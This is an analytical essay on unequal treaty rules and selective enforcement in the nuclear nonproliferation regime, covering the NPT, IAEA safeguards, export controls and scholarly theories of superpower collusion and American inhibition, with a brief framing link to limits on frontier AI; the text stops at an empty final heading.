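# Great-power hierarchy and selective enforcement in nuclear nonproliferation, with lessons for restraining frontier AI

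## The nuclear rules and the states they treat differently

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and export rules that governments use to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Its central treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring the weapons. The regime is therefore unequal by design, and it has also been enforced unequally. The governments that do most to enforce it, above all the United States, have punished some states for their nuclear programmes and tolerated the programmes of others, including several friendly states. Scholars of international politics disagree about whether this favouritism helps sustain the order or gradually weakens it. People who design international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at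 a given time) face a similar question, because those limits would probably also depend on a few powerful states with friends of their own.

### Five states and the rest

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (full text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (since succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. The definition names no country, but governments first signed the treaty in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, when it was already too late for any other state to qualify. A state that tests its first bomb today is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Only an amendment could change that, and under Article VIII each of the five can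 block an amendment.

The five promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Every other member promises not to receive the weapons, make them or seek help in making them (Article II), and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Article III). Nothing in the text obliges the five to accept inspectors or stops them from building more warheads. Article VI does commit all parties, including the five, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it is much less exact than the inspection rules. A founding member without the weapons had 180 days to open talks on its inspection agreement and eighteen months from the start of talks to bring it into force, while the only deadline for ending the arms race is "an early date".

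Article IV softens the division. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to do so are to help the others develop it. In *The Brittle Nuclear Order*, George Perkovich (2017) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reads the whole treaty as a set of such bargains, in which most states forgo nuclear weapons in return for civil nuclear cooperation and a promise that the armed states will work towards giving theirs up. Perkovich adds that governments contest the disarmament promise more than any other part.

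Almost every state has accepted these terms. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 1995 its parties agreed to extend it indefinitely. Yet nine states have nuclear weapons, and four of them are outside the recognised five. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building their arsenals. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Perkovich calls it the only state so far to have joined the treaty, violated it and acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty is legally easy to leave. Under Article X, a state must give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that it judges to have put its supreme interests at risk. Other members have never settled whether North Korea's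 withdrawal took legal effect, and the figure of 191 still includes it.

### Inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The kind of safeguards a state gets depends on its legal class (IAEA, 2021). A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT concludes a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty has a voluntary-offer agreement, in which the government lists facilities it is willing to open and the agency picks from the list. India, Pakistan and Israel have item-specific agreements, which apply only to the material and facilities named in them (IAEA, *Safeguards agreements*). These three states can therefore keep a plant that makes material for their weapons closed to inspectors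 without breaching their agreements.

Under comprehensive agreements, inspectors could account for what a government declared but had little means of finding what it hid. Secret work in Iraq and North Korea, which came to light in the early 1990s, exposed this weakness, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency wider access. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuges. They can also visit any facility on a site at short notice, take environmental samples over a wide area, and ask for access to undeclared locations when a state's account is inconsistent.

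The NPT does not require states to adopt the additional protocol, but most have. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025 (not the same 191 that are party to the NPT, since the IAEA's count includes India, Israel and Pakistan), and 144 of them also had additional protocols. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) treats the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together as the "current verification standard" under the NPT. A government that declines the protocol departs from that standard but violates no obligation, and much the same is true of an exporter that sells to such a government.

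### Exporters

Article III of the NPT forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, persuaded the main exporting governments that they needed stricter controls. They first met in London in November 1975, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. That meeting led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now sets common conditions for nuclear sales by its 48 participating governments. The NSG has no founding treaty, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export licences.

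According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), the central condition is that a non-nuclear-weapon state can buy only if it has a full-scope safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material and not just the shipment. Buyers must also guard what they buy and pass it on only under the same conditions. Stricter terms apply to enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 and can make either reactor fuel or weapon material, and to reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Since 2011, participants have been supposed to sell that technology only to states that have an additional protocol in force or, until they do, a suitable substitute approved by the IAEA's board.

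The NPT is a universal regime, meaning that any state may join on common terms, even if those terms give states different rights. The NSG is a club regime, in which a limited group makes and applies the rules and chooses its own members. A buyer outside the NSG faces conditions it had no part in writing, and the participants can agree among themselves to relax those conditions for one buyer.

The United States also has its own export rules. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American firms can export reactors, their critical components and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with Washington (a "123 agreement"). The partner must meet nine conditions, according to the Arms Control Association. Safeguards on whatever the United States supplies must last in perpetuity, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must have full-scope safeguards. The partner may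 not use American exports for military purposes. It needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or resell the material, and if it explodes a nuclear device made with that material, Washington can demand everything back. The nine conditions do not include the additional protocol. They also do not include a promise to forgo enrichment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) points out, although American negotiators have often sought both. In the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, they obtained the right to end cooperation if the Emirates enriched uranium at all.

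Section 123 also lets a president exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions after finding that insisting on it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation aims or would otherwise endanger the common defence. Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. A president can therefore get an agreement through Congress more easily by dropping a long-standing American demand that is not among the nine conditions than by waiving one of the conditions. Congress had to approve the agreement with India because it lacked full-scope safeguards, which are one of the conditions. The Saudi agreement of 2026 can take effect without a vote, even though it leaves out the additional protocol, because the nine conditions don't require one.

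### Unequal rules and unequal enforcement

A hegemon is a state powerful enough to shape and enforce international rules, in nuclear affairs usually the United States. A hierarchy is an order in which some states hold recognised rights or authority that others lack. Power and recognised authority do not always go together. The status of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT is hierarchical, because all the other parties accepted it when they joined. But no clause of the treaty appoints the United States as enforcer, and much of what it does in that role depends on its exports, aid, alliances and armed force.

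An exception is any arrangement, written or tacit, that lets a state do what the rules or the enforcer's usual policy deny to others. The definition includes policy because Israel is not bound by the NPT, and a definition based only on the treaty would exclude American acceptance of its arsenal, which most observers consider the clearest exception. Selective enforcement is punishing some states for conduct that the enforcer tolerates in others.

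Critics who call the nuclear order discriminatory may be objecting to inequality written into the rules or to unequal application of them. Someone who knew only the text of the NPT and the date of a country's first nuclear test could work out that country's duties, and its government could object to them before signing. The text doesn't show how the rules will be applied. To predict whether Washington will sanction a government for building a secret enrichment plant, one may have to know whether that government is an ally. A state can reasonably accept the written inequality in exchange for a safer world and still resent the unequal application, to which it never agreed. Another state might think the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states indefensible but have no complaint about its own treatment by inspectors.

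Different treatment does not by itself show favouritism. The IAEA deliberately inspects some countries more intensively than others. Its analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each technical route to weapon material and class the routes as near term (two years or less), medium term or long term (five years or more). They put the most effort into short routes and sensitive material. The IAEA describes this as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination", which is fair if it applies the same criteria to every state. A charge of selective enforcement therefore requires two states whose conduct was alike in the respects that matter, and such pairs are rare. An enforcer can nearly always point to some difference besides friendship, such as a missing treaty obligation or an existing bomb.

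The cases that dominate the argument fall into five kinds.

| Kind of unequal treatment | Example | What other states face |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty privilege | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | A ban on acquiring the weapons, with compulsory inspection |
| Tolerated outsider | Israel, which has an undeclared arsenal outside the NPT | American pressure or sanctions over weapons programmes |
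| Formal waiver | India, 2008: the NSG allows sales without full-scope safeguards | No sales unless safeguards cover all their nuclear material |
| Violation overlooked for a time | Pakistan in the 1980s: American aid continues while its weapons programme advances | Loss of aid under American nonproliferation law |
| Looser terms for a partner | Saudi Arabia, 2026: a 123 agreement with no additional protocol and a possible route to enrichment | American insistence on the protocol and resistance to new enrichment plants |

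Only the privilege of the five is written into the NPT. Pakistan, like India and Israel, had made no NPT commitment; it violated conditions that Congress had attached to aid. Saudi Arabia is the only country in the lower four rows that belongs to the treaty. Its agreement is the newest case and has the least history to judge by; AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects it to enter into force in December 2026. The NSG recorded its decision on India in a public document, which any other government can cite when it wants the same treatment. American tolerance of Israel's arsenal is harder to invoke as a precedent because no such document records it, although every diplomat knows of it.

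### Whether exceptions last

One view is that exceptions for friends are stable. The favoured state keeps its privilege, and the others keep complying because they gave up nuclear weapons for their own reasons and because the enforcer is still strong enough to refuse the next applicant. The opposing view is that exceptions weaken the order. Other governments ask for the same terms, or conclude that the rules bind only states without powerful friends, and they become less willing to accept new inspections or help punish violators. The number of withdrawals is a poor test of these views, since only one state has ever announced that it was leaving the NPT. Slower damage would show up in bargaining over export terms, refusals of the additional protocol, or conferences that end without agreement, as the treaty's last three reviews have, though each of these can have causes unrelated to favouritism.

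The third view is that the outcome depends on conditions, which might include whether the exception is public, whether the favoured state had ever accepted the rule, and how much the other members still need the enforcer. This is the easiest view to hold, because almost any history fits it if its defenders choose the conditions afterwards. It becomes a real alternative to the other two only when they say beforehand which exceptions they expect to last and which they expect to spread.

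## The view that rival superpowers enforce the rules together

Whether exceptions for friends last depends partly on who enforces the nuclear rules and what the enforcers gain by it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in almost everything else, enforced the rules together. They call this "collusion", meaning cooperation between rival great powers to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who reviewed the article alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, reports that Coe and Vaynman preferred "collusion" to "cooperation" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

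The theory has the unusual implication that exceptions for allies should be rare for as long as the collusion holds, because a superpower that lets its own ally build a bomb is cheating its rival.

### The grand bargain and the cartel

Diplomats and arms-control officials usually explain the NPT as a grand bargain. Like Perkovich, they see it as an exchange of restraint for civil nuclear help and a promise of disarmament. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, dispute this account, but it explains why so many governments signed voluntarily. In Coe and Vaynman's version, as Macdonald summarises it, most states preferred general restraint to a world full of nuclear powers, which is a simpler motive than the promised reactors.

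That preference depends on what other states do. A government may be content without a bomb while its neighbours have none, but reconsider when one of them starts a programme. The bargain can therefore fail even when most states want to keep it. Suppose thirty states could build weapons. Five want them whatever anyone else does, and each of the other twenty-five will abstain only while its main rivals abstain. If nobody stops the five, their rivals arm, then the rivals of those rivals, until only states with no nuclear-armed rival still abstain.

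The armed states also probably gave up little in return. The historian Dane Swango, whose research Gheorghe discusses, found that the United States conceded little by accepting Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, because it kept choosing whom to help according to its wider interests, as it had before the treaty. Gavin doubts that either superpower took Article IV or the disarmament promise in Article VI very seriously. Both superpowers also extended nuclear protection to their allies, which gave them a reason to keep more weapons. At the first conference to review the treaty, in 1975, the non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament, but they stayed in. If disarmament had been their main reason for joining, at least some of them would probably have left.

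In the competing account, the treaty is a cartel through which the existing nuclear powers keep out newcomers. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, presents it in much this way, as a product of American–Soviet diplomacy that privileged those powers. This explains why two enemies worked so hard on the same text, which the grand bargain account leaves unclear.

The difficulty with this view is that enforcement also harms the superpowers. Sanctions reduce their trade, threats strain their alliances and military strikes can start wars. If they had to coerce every state able to build a bomb, they would soon find that the harm outweighed the benefit. In practice, they coerced far fewer. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, writing in the same forum as Gavin, points out that preventive war against nuclear programmes has been exceedingly rare, and quotes the historian Roland Popp's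 judgement that coercion "was not a preferred option" for either superpower. A cartel can rely on threats that it seldom has to carry out only if few states are determined enough to test them.

### How the model works

Coe and Vaynman combine the two accounts. They argue that nonproliferation becomes widespread only if the superpowers coerce some states, as in the cartel, and that the superpowers can sustain this coercion only if most states comply voluntarily, as in the grand bargain. They base this on a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of players whose best choices depend on what the others do.

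The players are the two superpowers and the states that might seek nuclear weapons. The model assumes that the superpowers can stop any state that seeks weapons and that no other state can. Most of the other states would rather live without the bomb in a world where few have it. A few, the "spoilers", want it regardless of the wider consequences.

A willing state abstains if it expects the superpowers to stop the spoilers. The historian Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum with Macdonald, considers this expectation crucial because a government must believe that giving up the bomb will not leave it at a disadvantage to its peers. A spoiler abstains only under coercion. Each superpower weighs the value of the order to itself against its share of the effort of coercing all the spoilers. Restraint and enforcement therefore support each other. When governments expect enforcement, few need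 coercing and the effort stays small, but when they expect none, more start to arm, and stopping them can take more effort than the superpowers are willing to make.

Two enforcers can succeed where one would fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each superpower gains 20 from the order and that coercing a spoiler alone loses it 3. A superpower acting alone can coerce six spoilers and still come out ahead, because it loses only 18. Coercing a seventh would raise its loss to 21, more than it gains from the order. If two superpowers share the burden equally, each loses 1.5 per spoiler. Together they can coerce thirteen, losing 19.5 each, but a fourteenth would raise each one's loss to 21.

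| Spoilers to coerce | Net gain to one superpower acting alone | Net gain to each of two that share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | −10 | 5 |
| 13 | −19 | 0.5 |
| 14 | −22 | −1 |

With seven to thirteen spoilers, neither superpower would enforce the rules alone, but both gain by enforcing them together. If either stops, the other will stop too, and both lose the order. Free-riding becomes attractive when there are fewer spoilers. With four, one superpower would still gain 8 by doing all the work, while its rival could contribute nothing and gain the full 20. With fourteen, even perfect cooperation would leave both worse off than not enforcing the rules, so the order depends on how many states are willing to comply.

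Sharing the burden of enforcement is only one reason for the superpowers to collude. Macdonald notes that in the theory each superpower also needs the other's cooperation to avoid being exploited. A nuclear-armed ally can be useful to its patron, so a superpower that restrains its own allies is at a disadvantage if its rival helps an ally get nuclear weapons.

The same invented numbers can show the danger. Suppose there are ten spoilers, five in each bloc. Coercing its own five takes 15 from each superpower's benefit and leaves it a gain of 5. Suppose also that a nuclear-armed ally is worth 2 to its patron, and that every new nuclear state reduces the value of the order by 4 for each superpower. A superpower that exempts one ally saves 3, gains 2 and loses 4, so it ends with 6 instead of 5. Its rival falls from 5 to 1. The rival can recover a little by exempting one of its own allies, which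 leaves each superpower with 2. Both would have been better off exempting nobody, but neither will hold back for long unless it trusts the other to do the same. In this example, exempting one ally does damage by leading the other superpower to respond in kind, before any ordinary member of the treaty has complained.

### From arming friends to restraining them

In the 1950s neither superpower behaved as the theory describes. Coe and Vaynman, quoted by Roehrlich, explain that the two could have pushed for a treaty then, but until well into the 1960s each saw "substantial advantages" in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Miller similarly observes that when the American and Soviet lead over everyone else was greatest, the two governments spread nuclear technology to their clients and ignored and even assisted some allies' weapons work.

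During that decade, the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme, and the United States moved towards sharing its own weapons with its NATO allies. According to the historian Leopoldo Nuti, the most critical reviewer in the forum with Macdonald, the Eisenhower administration began to do so after the crises of 1956 and 1957 had shaken the alliance. The aim was partly to prevent an independent European bomb, but sharing increased European interest in nuclear weapons. When a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe in 1960, it found that American control over the weapons there had become dangerously weak in some places.

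Coe and Vaynman argue that experience with nuclear allies changed how both superpowers viewed proliferation. France tested a bomb in 1960 and pursued an increasingly independent line within NATO. China quarrelled openly with Moscow and tested in 1964. In a passage that Nuti quotes, Coe and Vaynman write that "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies" led the superpowers to reassess how proliferation affected their own alliances. Both became more concerned about this damage and more willing to accept the burdens of enforcement, so they agreed on the NPT.

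Article I was the crucial clause in the negotiations because it bans transfers of control over nuclear weapons as well as of the weapons themselves. Moscow wanted to keep West Germany away from NATO's weapons, while Washington had been considering a jointly manned allied nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force. Once the two had settled the wording, they worked together openly enough to present identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. Nuti accepts that Coe and Vaynman offer abundant evidence of collusion from then on. The superpowers pressed other states to accept the treaty, responded to signs of suspicious nuclear activity, and withheld assistance, reassurance and support from nuclear aspirants.

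The refusal of support is particularly good evidence for the theory. A state has reason to switch sides when its patron presses it to abandon a bomb, so a superpower that was only pretending to collude would have tried to win that state over.

### What happened to states that stayed out

Coe and Vaynman also assembled a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the NPT. They report that these reactions support the theory's predictions, and they conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

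If the theory is right, studies that compare treaty members with non-members could wrongly conclude that membership makes no difference. Both groups might rarely build weapons because the superpowers also coerce non-members. A state that stayed outside the treaty and gave up its programme under that pressure would be counted as evidence that the treaty is irrelevant, even though the regime stopped it.

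The data set is better evidence of how the superpowers behaved than of how much proliferation they prevented. When a government gave in to a threat early and signed, there was no refusal to record, so the threat's success is easy to miss. The claim that the superpowers substantially reduced proliferation comes from the theory, and it depends on the assumption that spoilers would have armed if left alone and that others would then have followed.

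This view also depends heavily on correctly distinguishing willing states from reluctant ones. Coe and Vaynman list Italy as an early supporter of the treaty and say it needed some diplomatic attention but no American pressure. Nuti, who has written extensively on Italy's nuclear policy, calls this "plainly wrong". Italy fought the treaty harder than Washington expected and ratified it only in 1975, later than any other West European ally except France. O'Mahoney (2020) also counts Italy, with Japan and South Korea, among the notable holdouts.

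One such mistake would not refute the theory, and a state that resists a treaty does not necessarily want a bomb. Still, such errors add up, because each one means that someone must spend resources persuading a state that was assumed to need no persuasion. In the illustration, if ten spoilers are counted and the true number is thirteen, the superpowers can still enforce the order, but they cannot if it is fourteen.

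O'Mahoney's three holdouts also fit poorly with the idea that a visible failure starts a chain of defections. All three ratified within about two years of India's nuclear test in May 1974, which O'Mahoney finds galvanised the treaty's supporters in the United States. This is consistent with the model if a failure leads the enforcers to try harder, which reassures the states that are willing to sign. But then one cannot predict whether other states will arm or sign without also knowing how the enforcers will respond to the failure.

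### Which states escape

If the superpowers can bear only so much enforcement, they will sometimes leave a state alone. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that the best state to spare is one that would be hard to coerce and whose bomb would prompt few others to arm. With fifteen spoilers in the illustration, the superpowers would have to spare at least two, and that would be worthwhile only if those two arsenals hardly reduced the value of the order. Friendship with one superpower is not in itself a reason to spare a state, but the superpowers can exempt a friend and still collude if the other superpower can tolerate the exception.

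Soviet policy towards India fits this expectation only in part. Nuti, drawing on documents collected by the historian Balazs Szalontai, reports that India's criticism of the draft treaty in 1967 and 1968 irritated Moscow because it might encourage West Germany to resist as well. When India carried out its test in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. One reason was that West Germany had by then accepted the treaty, so the Indian example could do less harm. The theory predicts this sort of calculation. The other reason was that a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China, which reflects the old logic of arming a useful friend, even though the NPT had been signed six years earlier. Later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations with Pakistan, Moscow was prepared to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistani nuclear facilities.

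Nuti finds that Washington behaved in almost the same way, accepting the nuclear ambitions of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan when Cold War needs were pressing. Both superpowers indulged friends while they continued to support the treaty together. This suggests that their collusion could survive more favouritism than a strict reading of the model allows. Each superpower may have considered the other's exceptions tolerable. They may also have paid less attention to each other's favourites than the theory supposes.

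Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's statement that neither superpower tried to interfere with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc. He cites Eliza Gheorghe's archival work on Romania, an unruly Soviet ally, where the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage independence from Moscow. This was a mild form of exploitation, since Washington was offering technology and not a bomb, but it was still an attempt to win over a rival's ally with nuclear favours, which the superpowers were supposed to have given up.

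### Parity and Germany

Nuti's main objection is about why the superpowers began to collude. In his view, strategic parity forced them together, as the Soviet Union became increasingly able to strike the United States the way the Americans could strike it. He thinks trouble with France and China may have influenced the superpowers, but neither was decisive.

While American territory was relatively safe, Washington could station missiles in Europe and even give allies some control over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally with that control could draw the United States into a catastrophe. Washington and Moscow both came to appreciate this danger through the crises over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Preventing war and centralising control became more important than sharing weapons to strengthen NATO, and nonproliferation was "partly an off-spring, not the cause"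 of that wider change.

Germany was central to Soviet concerns. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG," meaning West Germany. The same diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The timing also supports Nuti's view. From 1956 the Soviet Union supported schemes to limit nuclear weapons in central Europe, including the Polish Rapacki Plan of 1957, well before the first nuclear test by China, which had by then fallen out with Moscow.

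The American evidence is more mixed. Miller says the compromises needed for the NPT came only after the shock of China's test, and cites Swango's finding that American officials then feared proliferation would get out of control and erode US dominance. This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that the spread of weapons was an important cause in its own right. But China was an American enemy, so Washington learned nothing from its test about disobedient allies. Miller sees two great powers "learning on the job" and reacting to events when their technological lead was already shrinking. They differ from the theory's far-sighted players, who calculate the value of an order in advance. Roehrlich asks how earlier cooperation fits in, such as the creation of the IAEA between 1953 and 1957 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. If the superpowers could already work together on nuclear matters in the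 1950s, their shift to cooperation was more gradual than the theory implies.

These objections weaken Coe and Vaynman's history more than their account of enforcement. The model requires both superpowers to value the order highly, and it works the same way if the reason is fear of a German bomb. But the reason affects which exceptions are dangerous. If Moscow valued the treaty mainly because it bound West Germany, an American exception for Bonn would probably have ended the collusion, while exceptions for distant states did little to threaten it. Moscow would also have had less interest in coercing anyone else once West Germany had signed, which fits its silence over India in 1974. The damage from an exception would then depend on what the other enforcer fears most, so counting spoilers would not be enough to estimate it.

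### More or fewer than two enforcers

Macdonald finds the argument convincing for the Cold War but notes that the model assumes two superpowers. She asks what happens when only one remains and must bear the growing burden of enforcement alone. In the illustration, losing the Soviet Union as a partner would cut the number of spoilers the United States could coerce from thirteen to six. By that reasoning, the regime should have weakened after 1991.

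The nonproliferation regime grew stronger in some respects after the Cold War. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 NPT conference, shows how the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to have the treaty extended indefinitely and without conditions, which the two Cold War superpowers together had been unable to achieve. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that great powers are most successful at blocking proliferation when there is only one of them, less successful when there are two, and least successful when there are several. She also argues that intense rivalry makes them less effective. Her explanation is that suppliers of nuclear technology compete for customers, buyers play them off against one another, and only the great powers can restrain the competition.

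Gheorghe's count of new nuclear states fits this ranking. Seven states acquired weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, during which another state gave them up. However, the numbers are small, and two of the first seven were the superpowers. The decline up to 1990 also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since it followed the superpowers' agreement on the treaty. The two theories differ on the period after the Cold War, and the emergence of only one new nuclear state in those twenty-four years favours Gheorghe's.

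The illustration held the cost of coercing a state at 3 however many great powers there were. Coe and Vaynman's theory would have to let that cost vary, because a state under pressure from one superpower can turn to a rival as another possible supplier and protector. If removing that alternative halves the cost to 1.5, a lone superpower can handle thirteen spoilers, as many as two perfect colluders could. Real collusion was less than perfect, as the Romanian case suggests, so one unrivalled enforcer might well do better than two. The lone enforcer also has no partner that could retaliate in kind if it exempts a friend, so the particular check on favouritism that the theory describes disappears.

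States other than the superpowers also mattered. Nuti objects to the assumption that only the superpowers can stop a proliferator, since Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. A third enforcer like Israel reduces the burden on each superpower, to 1.5 per state in the illustration, but it picks targets according to its own fears. Allies could also make enforcement harder. Miller notes that France and West Germany used sensitive technology to win export contracts in the 1970s, despite their ties to Washington. Britain and Canada, both weaker than the United States, wanted tighter export controls than it did.

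Macdonald also asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is already eroding the regime. With three enforcers, each one's burden in the illustration falls to 1 per spoiler, so they could coerce twenty spoilers. But each would then have to trust two rivals, instead of one, not to make an exception for a friend.

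## The view that a dominant state restrains friends and enemies alike

Coe and Vaynman explain the nuclear order by interests that two rivals shared, while the historian Francis Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, attributes it mostly to the United States. He argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences wherever it failed. He calls this effort inhibition and says that Washington directed it at friends and enemies alike, often regardless of their politics or alliance status. If he is right, an ally that gets the bomb has usually done so despite American policy and owes little to American favour.

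### A third grand strategy

A grand strategy is a government's long-term view of what it wants in the world and how to get it. Historians usually attribute two to the United States after 1945: containment, or stopping Soviet expansion, and openness, or spreading free trade and liberal capitalism. Gavin adds inhibition as a separate third strategy because it explains conduct that the other two don't easily explain. He points out in *To Stem the Tide* (2015) that American alliances often expanded after the Soviet Union collapsed. During the Cold War, Washington also worked with Moscow against the nuclear ambitions of its own allies, and even asked the Soviet Union to join in military strikes on China's weapons programme.

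Gavin thinks the United States has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons more to preserve its freedom of action than out of fear of attack. He accepts much of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's premise that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, which led Waltz to conclude that "more may be better". Nuclear weapons give their owners more security than any other weapon ever has, Gavin writes, and anyone who used one against the United States would be committing suicide. But the security that other states gain limits the United States, whose conventional forces could otherwise reach almost any country. He gives North Korea as an example of a weak state whose bomb affects what Washington can do.

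Many American arms controllers would disagree that this description fits them. The reviewer of Gavin's essays in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk* sees some validity in it but replies that the norm against proliferation matters most. A government that cares mainly about that norm has to worry about any exception that others might cite, whereas one that cares mainly about its own freedom of action can ask where the new arsenal would limit what it can do.

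### Treaties, threats and guarantees

Gavin groups the tools of inhibition into legal measures, coercion and assurance. The main legal measure is the NPT, which was used to keep West Germany from getting the bomb and was stricter than the promise Bonn had already made. In 1954 Bonn had promised not to produce nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left it free to produce them elsewhere. When President Kennedy asked in November 1961 whether the promise still held, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer replied that it did as long as "circumstances remain unchanged" (Lanoszka 2018, *Atomic Assurance*). The NPT's ban applies everywhere, and a member that wants to leave because circumstances have changed must follow the treaty's formal withdrawal procedure.

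American negotiators also had to make the treaty acceptable to West Germany. According to the French research institute Ifri (2017), the American and Soviet drafters worded Articles I and II to be compatible with NATO's nuclear arrangements. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured the West Germans that the treaty would not affect the "two-key" system, under which allied forces operated the delivery vehicles while Americans controlled the warheads. According to a declassified record in the National Security Archive, he also assured them that it would not affect the right of a future federated European state to possess nuclear weapons. The treaty thus barred West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons but let it keep a role in using American ones.

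Between 1974 and 1976 the United States used coercion to try to end South Korea's weapons work. South Korea responded by ratifying the NPT and giving up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and its agreements with Washington still keep it from reprocessing. Lanoszka regards this as a qualified success. The state of South Korea's programme made it an easy target, and the country kept violating safeguards into the early 1980s.

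The following year, President Carter's plan to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea called American assurances there into question. In mid-1977 the American ambassador met officials and scientists to discuss how to keep South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. One scientist proposed that the United States extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella it already gave Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had an alliance treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional troops stationed with them, more than by declarations or even nuclear deployments. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, and South Korea did not build a bomb.

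In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin extends the argument to the American arsenal. The United States faced almost no threat of invasion, yet it spent more on nuclear weapons than anyone else and kept trying to stay ahead in quality after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Gavin attributes much of this to the needs of allies. A government under Soviet threat would do without a bomb only if it believed Washington would defend it. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, that promise was hard to believe unless the United States could hope to destroy many of those missiles first. So the United States bought accurate weapons and the intelligence to aim them, partly to persuade its allies that they did not need their own bombs.

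By this point a great deal of American security policy counts as inhibition. In the forum with Maddux, Macdonald raises this problem about a shorter list, which includes civil nuclear cooperation, tactical weapons on allied territory and the planned Multilateral Force, and begins to wonder what would not count. Her criticism is mild, since she thinks Gavin and like-minded scholars have so far used the archives well enough to show what officials intended, but she expects this to get harder as the list grows. The list already includes both sharing weapons with allies and refusing to share them, because either can pass as a way to discourage allies from building their own. Historians can distinguish policies meant to inhibit proliferation from those that merely had that effect only if they have evidence about motives.

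That evidence does not always support Gavin. He writes that putting nonproliferation ahead of deep quarrels with Iran was in line with the policies of every president since Truman. But Eisenhower was willing to let West Germany, an ally, have the bomb because it would help against Moscow. His grounds were "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Roehrlich suspects that officials, too, have exaggerated the consistency of American policy when it suited them. The Johnson administration claimed in its papers that every American government since the Second World War had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but it left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, which many scholars think made proliferation easier.

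### Who loses when a friend gets the bomb

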